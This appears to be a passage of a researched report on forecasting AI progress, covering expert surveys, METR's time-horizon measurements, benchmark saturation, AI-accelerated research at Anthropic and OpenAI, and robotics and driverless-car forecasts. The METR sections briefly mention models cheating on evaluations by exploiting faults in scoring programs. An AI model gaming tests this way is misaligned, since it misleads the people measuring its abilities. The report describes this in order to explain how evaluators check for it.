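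Forecast dates have also moved in both directions on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from many forecasters. Sarma and colleagues report that its median date for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The median had been about 2031 at the start of 2025, so it moved back about two years over the following year, even though models were improving quickly.

Participants in the 2022 tournament also expected too much of climate technology, so they were not cautious about technology in general. Experts forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with forecasts of $3.50 and $4.50. Forecasts for driverless cars have often been too early as well.

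### How the question changes the answer

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked published AI researchers about human-level AI since 2016. It puts the question in two forms. It defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor" as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern what is feasible, not what employers have adopted.

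An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The dates ought to be about the same. Here are the years by which respondents gave each a 50% chance:

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

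The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The 2022 and 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) and its later journal version. AI Impacts did not publish the fourth round until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a news report by the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, the survey's organisers do not know why the answers about tasks and occupations differ so much. People may picture something different when they hear "occupation", such as a surgeon or a judge, than when they hear "task".

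AI Impacts also gives some respondents a probability, such as 50%, and asks for a year, while it gives others a year and asks for a probability. The second version produces later dates. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such changes in wording can shift the result by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Answers also depend on who replies. In 2016, Asian respondents expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years and North Americans in 74.

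The earlier of the two dates, 2047, has had far more publicity. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalysed the 2023 survey answers, pooling both questions, and put the median at 2073, 26 years later. The answers also leave the far future very uncertain. The same page reports that, with the earlier method and the occupation question alone, the chance of full automation does not reach 80% until 2843.

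Even forecasting specialists can describe forecasts incorrectly. The Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked its panelists what share of the panel would later choose each description as the best match. It then reported the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios, but a panelist could be certain of moderate progress and still expect a fifth of the panel to choose "rapid". *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also argued that respondents had no way to reject all three scenarios. The institute corrected its description of the results, as readers acknowledged in comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

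### Current disagreement over general AI

Forecasters in 2026 disagree by decades, partly because they are dating different things.

| Source | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernews poll, October 2026 | AI handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person | 22.3% say it exists; 24.3% say within two years |
| Authors of *AI 2027*, February 2026 | AGI | 2029 to 2032 |
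| Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI by the website's own, fairly low bar | about 2033 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists, by a demanding definition | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if before 2100 |

The last forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey conducted between 20 April and 11 May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming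 they do, experts put the chance of agreement at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

News reports often drop the "if". Multiplying by the 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The year in which the experts consider AGI as likely as not to have arrived is therefore somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (This treats the median answers as if they belonged to one person, which is only an approximation.)

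The Cybernews poll, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, is more recent but covers only 103 researchers. About two-thirds thought AGI existed already or would within five years, including 19.4% who expected it in three to five years. Yet 52.4% said that reaching it requires a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have given both answers. Unless they misunderstood a question, most of this group were presumably predicting when a discovery would be made without knowing what it would be. This is consistent with Popper's argument, but they can't predict the date of a breakthrough that hasn't happened by extending a trend.

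Different definitions explain only part of the spread. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts fell far short of the warnings from the heads of AI companies.

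Employees of those companies also tend to expect more than academics do. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical that automated AI research would lead to explosive growth. It is hard to know which group to trust. Company staff see models and internal results that outsiders don't, but their employers need investors, and Sarma and colleagues point out that the firms spending the most on AI often make the boldest claims about dates. Surveys of published authors, by contrast, probably underrepresent researchers at frontier companies, which now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. Only about 10% of those invited to the latest round replied.

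The boldest forecasts will soon prove right or wrong. Sarma and colleagues quote Anthropic's prediction that "powerful AI systems" would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. In November 2026, Croxton reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts warned superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, as AI speeds up research on its successors.

### Biased or merely large errors

Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. Benchmark scores since 2021 mostly support this. The four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament were not independent, because larger models and better training raised scores on all four. Forecasters who missed those changes would have been wrong four times for much the same reason. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that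 all four would happen, and the experts' probabilities a chance of about 1 in 500. The results still point to a bias, but they are closer to one or two surprises than to four.

Forecasts of general AI don't show the same tendency. Simon's date was far too early, and the *AI 2027* scenario has so far been too fast. In surveys of researchers, the expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 at the end of 2024. If respondents had simply pushed the date back as time passed, the wait would have stayed constant, so they probably reacted to real progress. But revising a forecast doesn't show that the old one was wrong, and nobody can score either until the event happens or the date passes. The 18-year wait also falls within the 15 to 25 years that Armstrong and Sotala found so common.

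The difference may arise because a benchmark gives developers a fixed target. They can see which questions a model fails and train it on similar ones, and sometimes the questions themselves end up in the training data. General AI also requires abilities that benchmarks don't test, and forecasters can easily overlook some of them. So a forecaster who underestimates progress on benchmarks could still expect machines to replace most workers too soon.

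Accuracy on short-range questions doesn't show whose long-range views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the questions resolved so far had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and superforecasters didn't change each other's views much in four months of argument, even though they had incentives to share their best reasons.

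Bengio and colleagues think AI progress could plausibly slow or stop, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically by 2030. The tournament's next questions will also be resolved that year, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022, the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

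## Why measured trends are hard to extend

In the 2022 tournament, even the forecasters' combined judgement did no better than extending the current trend. Many people forecast AI progress by extending trends, most often the trend in time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, measures it for leading models. The horizon has grown fairly regularly since 2019, but extending the trend by even a year or two is difficult.

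### How METR estimates a time horizon

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues at METR introduced the measure in March 2025. An estimate takes five steps.

1. METR assembles a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, attempt the tasks. METR averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.
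3. The model attempts each task six times, using software tools. Staff then check the runs for cheating, such as exploiting a fault in the scoring program.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time for a task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.
5. METR plots the horizons of many models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

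One way to write the curve in step 4 is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $P$ is the chance of success, $t$ the human time, $h$ the 50% horizon and $\beta$ a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 4 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a one-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task and 20% on a 16-hour task.

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, and models usually finish much faster. A model's success rate also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on the first version of the suite. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

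The human completion times are also for people new to the project. An employee who knows the code could often finish sooner, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample. METR concedes much of the first point. Its tasks rarely involve other people or agents, scarce resources or mistakes with serious consequences, and its staff found that models do worse on messier work.

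*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis posted on the online forum LessWrong, bears on the second. It treated the human times as uncertain instead of exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Witkin's complaint therefore seems to affect the height of the line much more than its slope. The slope could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger professionals, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this. An error in height still matters to a forecaster, because a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which could shift a forecast by three and a half to eight months at the rates METR has published.

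### The choice of starting year

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend. The doubling time was 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

Suppose someone wants to know when a model will manage a task that takes a person a working month, about 167 hours. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, could manage tasks that take a person about 12 hours. Reaching 167 hours would take $\log_2(167/12) \approx 3.8$ doublings.

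| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Time for 3.8 doublings | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 2 years | early 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 16 months | mid-2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 11 months | January 2027 |

The starting point is also uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. A model that started at 66 hours and improved at the fastest of the three rates would reach a working month in about four months, while one that started at 5 hours and improved at the slowest rate would take 2.7 years.

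The measured trend also depends on the tasks used. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on METR's old task suite and 89 days on the new one. Switching suites raised the estimated horizon of GPT-5 by 55% and lowered that of one early version of GPT-4 by 57%. METR considers the new suite better overall, but acknowledges that it probably measures a slightly different quantity.

The best starting year depends on why the pace changed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, found that several measures of ability began to rise faster in 2024, at about the time developers introduced reasoning models. If reinforcement learning can continue to deliver such gains, the years before 2024 are a poor guide. But developers could quickly multiply the computation they used for reinforcement learning because it was a small part of the total, and they can't keep doing so once it is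 a large part. A forecaster who uses 89 days assumes that this slowdown is still some way off.

Part of the acceleration may also come from the unit of measurement. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. The analysis found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. A modest improvement can therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours requires a much larger one.

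Leading models crossed that easy stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 had one of about 40 minutes. This probably makes progress in those years look faster than it was. After that stretch, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every four months or slightly less. Two models are too few to establish the doubling time, but this pace is closer to 109 days than to 89 or 196.

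Researchers also have to choose which type of curve to fit. METR compared several on models released up to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR didn't try an S-shaped curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, because growth had shown no sign of slowing. When data cover only the early part of such a curve, tiny differences in the measurements lead to very different estimates of where it levels off. The exponential's good fit is therefore hardly any evidence of when growth will slow.

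### When the tests run out

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. Its January suite contained only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of them, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, the task length at which its estimated success rate falls to 50% lies beyond the data, and small changes in the results can change that length a lot. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR began warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

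Cheating also complicates measurement. A model that fools the scoring program hasn't done the task, but it might have been able to do it honestly. In 2026, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol three different values, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated.

METR published a new set of measurements on 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and tasks that call for judgement. In one judgement task, models designed new tests of AI ability, none of which METR's researchers found useful. In another, models rated philosophical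 arguments and did worse than people. Models continued to improve quickly at tasks that a program can check.

Longer tasks let METR measure stronger models, but timing people on them is expensive, since one attempt at a month-long task costs a month of a professional's salary. People also have to score the tasks that require judgement, and they may disagree. Choosing a research direction and spotting a misleading result both require such judgement, so tests without it leave out much of what AI would need to do research on its own.

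Other benchmarks have stopped being useful even faster. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard math problems, lasted 14 months. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score was about 5% at the launch in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. The later score is on a corrected set of 43 problems, down from the original 50. In June, Epoch AI had found and addressed errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers of FrontierMath.

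ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. When the test was released in March 2026, the best score was 0.5%. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two results for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% when run with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. A trend through these scores would show the test as either nearly two-thirds solved or almost completely solved, depending on which September result it used.

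A benchmark can also mark correct answers as wrong. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software bugs, and developers long used it to compare coding models. OpenAI audited 138 of its problems that OpenAI's models often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of those problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. Frontier models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. Because the faulty tests lowered scores and the exposure during training raised them, the old scores are hard to correct.

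When a benchmark saturates, forecasters move to a new one, which has no history. They can link the two only through models tested on both. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried this with the seven models that METR had measured on both of its suites. One doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, so a forecaster can't simply shift one trend line to meet the other. With only seven models, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 1.4.

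Costa set out to forecast AI milestones but ended up auditing the public evidence. His sample, which ends on 12 August 2026, contains 62 AI systems. He found an estimate of training compute for 43 of them and a METR time horizon for 26, but only seven had both. Developers of closed models tend not to disclose compute, and METR had not measured any of the open-weight models in the sample. None of the closed models from 2026 had a compute estimate.

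Lawmakers choosing a compute threshold would want to know what length of task a model can manage after, say, $10^{26}$ FLOP of training. Costa's sample of the public record has seven data points, all from older closed models that also differ from one another in design, data and training method.

Costa also found that 52 of 71 quantitative results (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. If METR's tasks or human times are consistently biased, most of those results share the bias. The audit is a single-author preprint, and Costa selected the systems partly for the data he needed, so the percentages don't describe all AI evaluation. The shortage of models with both kinds of data is easier to check than his statistical results, because it depends mainly on what companies and METR have published.

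### If AI speeds up its own development

If AI starts doing the research that produces better AI, the rate of progress could change, and even a perfect record of past progress would not be enough to predict it.

Let $A$ be the level of AI ability and $A'$ its increase per year, so that $A'/A$ is the growth rate. Suppose AI systems do the research, and research effort therefore grows in proportion to $A$. Let $k$ be the return to effort: doubling the effort multiplies the pace of progress by $2^k$. Let $d$ be the rate at which ideas get harder to find: each doubling of ability divides the pace by $2^d$. Then

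$$\frac{A'}{A} = cA^{k-d}$$

where $c$ is the growth rate at the start, when $A = 1$. Everything depends on whether $k$ is larger than $d$. Each doubling of ability multiplies the growth rate by $2^{k-d}$, so progress speeds up if $k$ is larger and slows down if $d$ is larger. The table shows how long successive doublings take if ability would double once a year at the initial rate.

| $k$ | $d$ | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
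|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 10.1 months | 7.2 months | 5.1 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 14.3 months | 20.3 months | 28.7 months |

A small change in assumptions makes a large difference to later growth. All three rows start at the same rate, but ability takes less than two years to increase eightfold in the top row and more than five in the bottom row. Someone who measured only the first few months could hardly tell the three apart.

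In the top row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that ability would become infinite after 2 years and 11 months, which is impossible. Genewein and colleagues call such growth hyperbolic and expect physical and practical limits to slow it into an S-shaped curve long before that point. They consider it unknown where those limits lie for automated AI research.

Regular growth in the past doesn't show that $k$ and $d$ are equal, because most of the research effort behind it didn't come from AI. Companies bought more chips and hired more people every year. Ideas may have been getting harder to find quite quickly while rising spending made up for it. To estimate $k$ and $d$, researchers need good measures of both ability and effort, which are hard to get.

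### Evidence from inside the companies

The best independent evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to internal data and to scores of unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

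METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but calls that figure very uncertain. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the extra 0.9 would mean that AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast.

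The estimate of 1.9 is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the tests have clear answers. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up.

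Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions in remarks reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster.

The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Thezvi also says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But METR found that people still run the research at Anthropic and use AI mainly as an assistant.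 In the growth model, AI supplies the effort, so a speed-up from assistance doesn't show whether $k$ exceeds $d$.

Staff impressions are a much worse guide. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, partly because people gave them with little thought and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor.

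The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives more detail about individual tasks, though OpenAI collected and scored the data itself. It estimates how often coding agents completed real research tasks without help. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring a training run to 35% for launching one and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that people sometimes have to correct work that looked finished.

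In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such company data to argue that METR's trend line greatly overstates what AI can do in practice. He calculates that the 80% horizon, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart give lengths 33 and 41 times greater, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predict.

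OpenAI's published figures partly support him, but the conclusion depends on the success rate. If one fits METR's type of curve to the two task lengths, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as their midpoints, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to about 2 hours and 10 minutes in October. That is one doubling every five months, slower than METR's recent trend but faster than its trend since 2019. The 80% horizon hardly moves, from about 13 minutes to 16. (With only two points for each month, the 80% figures are a long extrapolation. Researchers may also have given agents harder tasks as the models improved.)

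Models at OpenAI have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. A 50% chance of saving three hours is very useful to a researcher who can quickly see whether an attempt failed, but of little use to an automated process that needs 20 steps in a row to go right. Naam's evidence therefore counts more strongly against imminent full recursive self-improvement than against the claim that AI already speeds up human researchers.

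METR also expected part of the difference between test and workplace. Naam acknowledges that an expert in a field may finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's professionals, who start without background in it. That would explain much of a 33-fold gap, but not all of it.

Better access does not always produce a clear answer either. Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for the automation of research. METR's reviewers saw extensive private data for their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but could say only that it was plausible those models had already crossed the threshold.

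### Data, money and the time experiments take

Whether or not ideas get harder to find, research needs other things that AI can't produce by thinking faster. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. Its staff say they are not confident in this conclusion and their view of possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

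Developers have already used much of the best human writing to train models. Genewein and colleagues think developers may overcome this limit fairly smoothly by training models on data that the models generate as they act in simulations and in the real world. Like reinforcement learning, this method works most easily where a program can check the answers. Where only a person can judge the result, good new data remains slow and expensive to produce, so a data shortage could leave AI improving quickly at some kinds of work and slowly at others.

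The trend has depended on rising spending more than is apparent from the smooth lines. If spending on computing hardware kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, as it has over the past decade, it would be almost 100 times higher in five years. If the cost of developing a leading system rose equally fast, it would go from the hundreds of millions of dollars that Bengio and colleagues estimate to tens of billions. Investors may pay that if revenue keeps up, though shortages of chips and electricity could stop them from spending it. If spending stopped rising, effective compute in Genewein and colleagues' calculation would grow by a factor of about 4.5 a year instead of 10.

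Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. This is compatible with METR's analysis, which ruled out only faster growth in *training compute*. A company can also spend more on staff, small experiments and running AI agents. If those explain much of the acceleration, AI's own contribution is smaller than 80%, and progress depends more on budgets that can't grow this fast for long.

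The agents are becoming a significant cost. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September. If use kept growing at that rate for twelve more months, it would reach about $780,000 a day, so growth has to slow even if the agents keep improving.

Experiments also take time, and an agent that monitors a training run perfectly doesn't make the chips any faster. Suppose that half the time needed to develop a new model goes on work that AI can do 12 times faster, the figure that Anthropic's employees gave, and the other half on waiting for experiments. Development then takes

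$$\frac{0.5}{12} + 0.5 \approx 0.54$$

of the original time, which makes it about 1.85 times as fast. That is close to METR's estimate of 1.9, though the half is only an assumption and the match may be a coincidence. In this example, even an infinitely fast AI researcher could do no more than double the pace. To go further, the company would have to run more experiments at once, make each one shorter, or learn enough from small models to need fewer large runs.

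## Why robotics is hard to forecast

Waiting for experiments slows robotics research even more than it slows research on language models. A company can test thousands of copies of a program at once, but a robot that practises washing cups needs a physical arm, real cups and someone to clean up when it breaks them. Its developers have to get the motors and sensors right as well as the software, and make a heavy machine safe around people.

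### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that animals evolved their skill at seeing and moving over many millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People use the older skills without effort and so underestimate how hard they are.

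Another explanation is a shortage of training data. People have written down a huge amount of reasoning, but they have recorded very little about how they handle objects, such as how firmly they grip a wet plate. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If handling objects is hard because it is so complex, progress may stay slow for a long time, but if the main problem is missing data, progress could speed up once somebody collects enough.

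Deep learning has weakened the half of the paradox that concerns perception. Rodney Brooks, who has worked in AI and robotics since 1976 and founded several robot companies, recalls in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) that neural networks improved slowly for about 30 years and then unexpectedly beat many other approaches to computer vision. He points out that driving needs only three controls (steering, engine and brakes), while a humanoid robot has around 80 joints.

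AI has improved much less at physical work in cluttered places than at mathematics. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. A year later, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks wrote that nobody had yet shown, even in a laboratory, a robot that could get around almost any American home.

### Data, simulation and hardware

A general robot-control model takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and produces movements. Developers often start from a model trained on images and text from the web, which helps it recognise the cup but doesn't teach it how hard to squeeze. For that they need records of movement, which they commonly collect by teleoperation. A person steers the robot through a task while software records the images and commands, and developers then train the model to reproduce the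 commands.

Collecting training data with robots is slow. A large language model might plausibly be trained on 15 trillion tokens, which would take a person about 86,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. A thousand robots recording day and night would take about 86 years to collect that many hours of data.

The comparison is crude, because an hour of video and robot joint measurements contains far more numbers than the text a person reads in an hour, though many of those numbers are repetitive. Children also learn to handle objects within a few years, and nobody knows how much data a robot needs, so the gap could be much smaller than the calculation suggests. Brooks argues that humanoid companies are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing from it. For example, a video of someone folding a shirt shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press.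 If he is right, the size of the gap may matter less, because more hours of the same data would not help much.

In simulation, a robot can practise for years of simulated time in a few days. But simulators only approximate friction, contact and the way cloth bends, and a model can learn movements that work only because of the simulator's errors. Developers reduce this problem by randomly varying the simulated weights, surfaces and lighting during training. Rigid objects are easier to simulate than food, cables or laundry. Developers still have to test the trained model on a real robot to find out whether the simulator was accurate enough.

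Hardware is also slow to change. A developer can send corrected software to every robot overnight, but fixing a weak wrist requires a new part, a supplier and another round of tests. Motors and gears wear, so the same command may produce a slightly different movement after a year. Good machines can still last, and one of Brooks's Sawyer robots ran in an Oregon factory for 35,236 hours, or about four years of continuous work. Industrial robots must also have a red button that cuts power to the motors. Sawyer had no legs, but a walking robot that loses power may fall on the person who pressed the button.

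### How much driving shows that a car is safe

Even when a robot works, rare failures make it hard to know whether it works well enough. In 2016, researchers at RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to match the safety record of American drivers, who had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the true rate is $r$ deaths per mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without a death is approximately $e^{-rn}$. To show with 95% confidence that a car is no worse than the human rate, this chance must fall to 5%:

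$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{r} = \frac{2.996}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the same figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years.

Most safe cars would fail this test, which requires them to drive a set distance without a death. A car as safe as a human driver has a 5% chance of passing, and one with half the human death rate has a 22% chance. After a single death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. RAND estimates that showing a 20% improvement on human drivers would take 5 billion miles, although *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) argues that the statistical distribution behind that estimate is inaccurate when fatal crashes are few.

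In April 2016, the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to Fortune (2016). Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. At its recent pace, it would have passed 275 million within days.

*Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but the human death rate also includes crashes of this kind. That rate covers motorways and country roads too, so it is a poor comparison for taxis on city streets. Waymo's software has also changed over time, so its early miles are weaker evidence about today's cars.

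Developers can use more than miles driven to judge whether a car is safe. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that nobody puts a car on the road without earlier evidence of its safety, and that researchers should ask how much the driving adds to that evidence. They can also study more common events, such as injuries, which give a statistical answer sooner.

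### Driverless cars since 2017

Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. His count is strict, and someone who allowed driverless taxis to have remote human help might credit some of them. Companies have kept making such promises. In October 2025, Tesla's chief executive said that its supervised taxi service in Austin would grow to 500 cars that year. A month later he spoke of doubling the fleet, which had started with about 30.

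Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. A car from its main early rival, Cruise, dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise's owner, General Motors, suspended operations in 2023 and closed the service the next year. By late September 2026, Waymo had more than 4,000 taxis in 15 American cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. It provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

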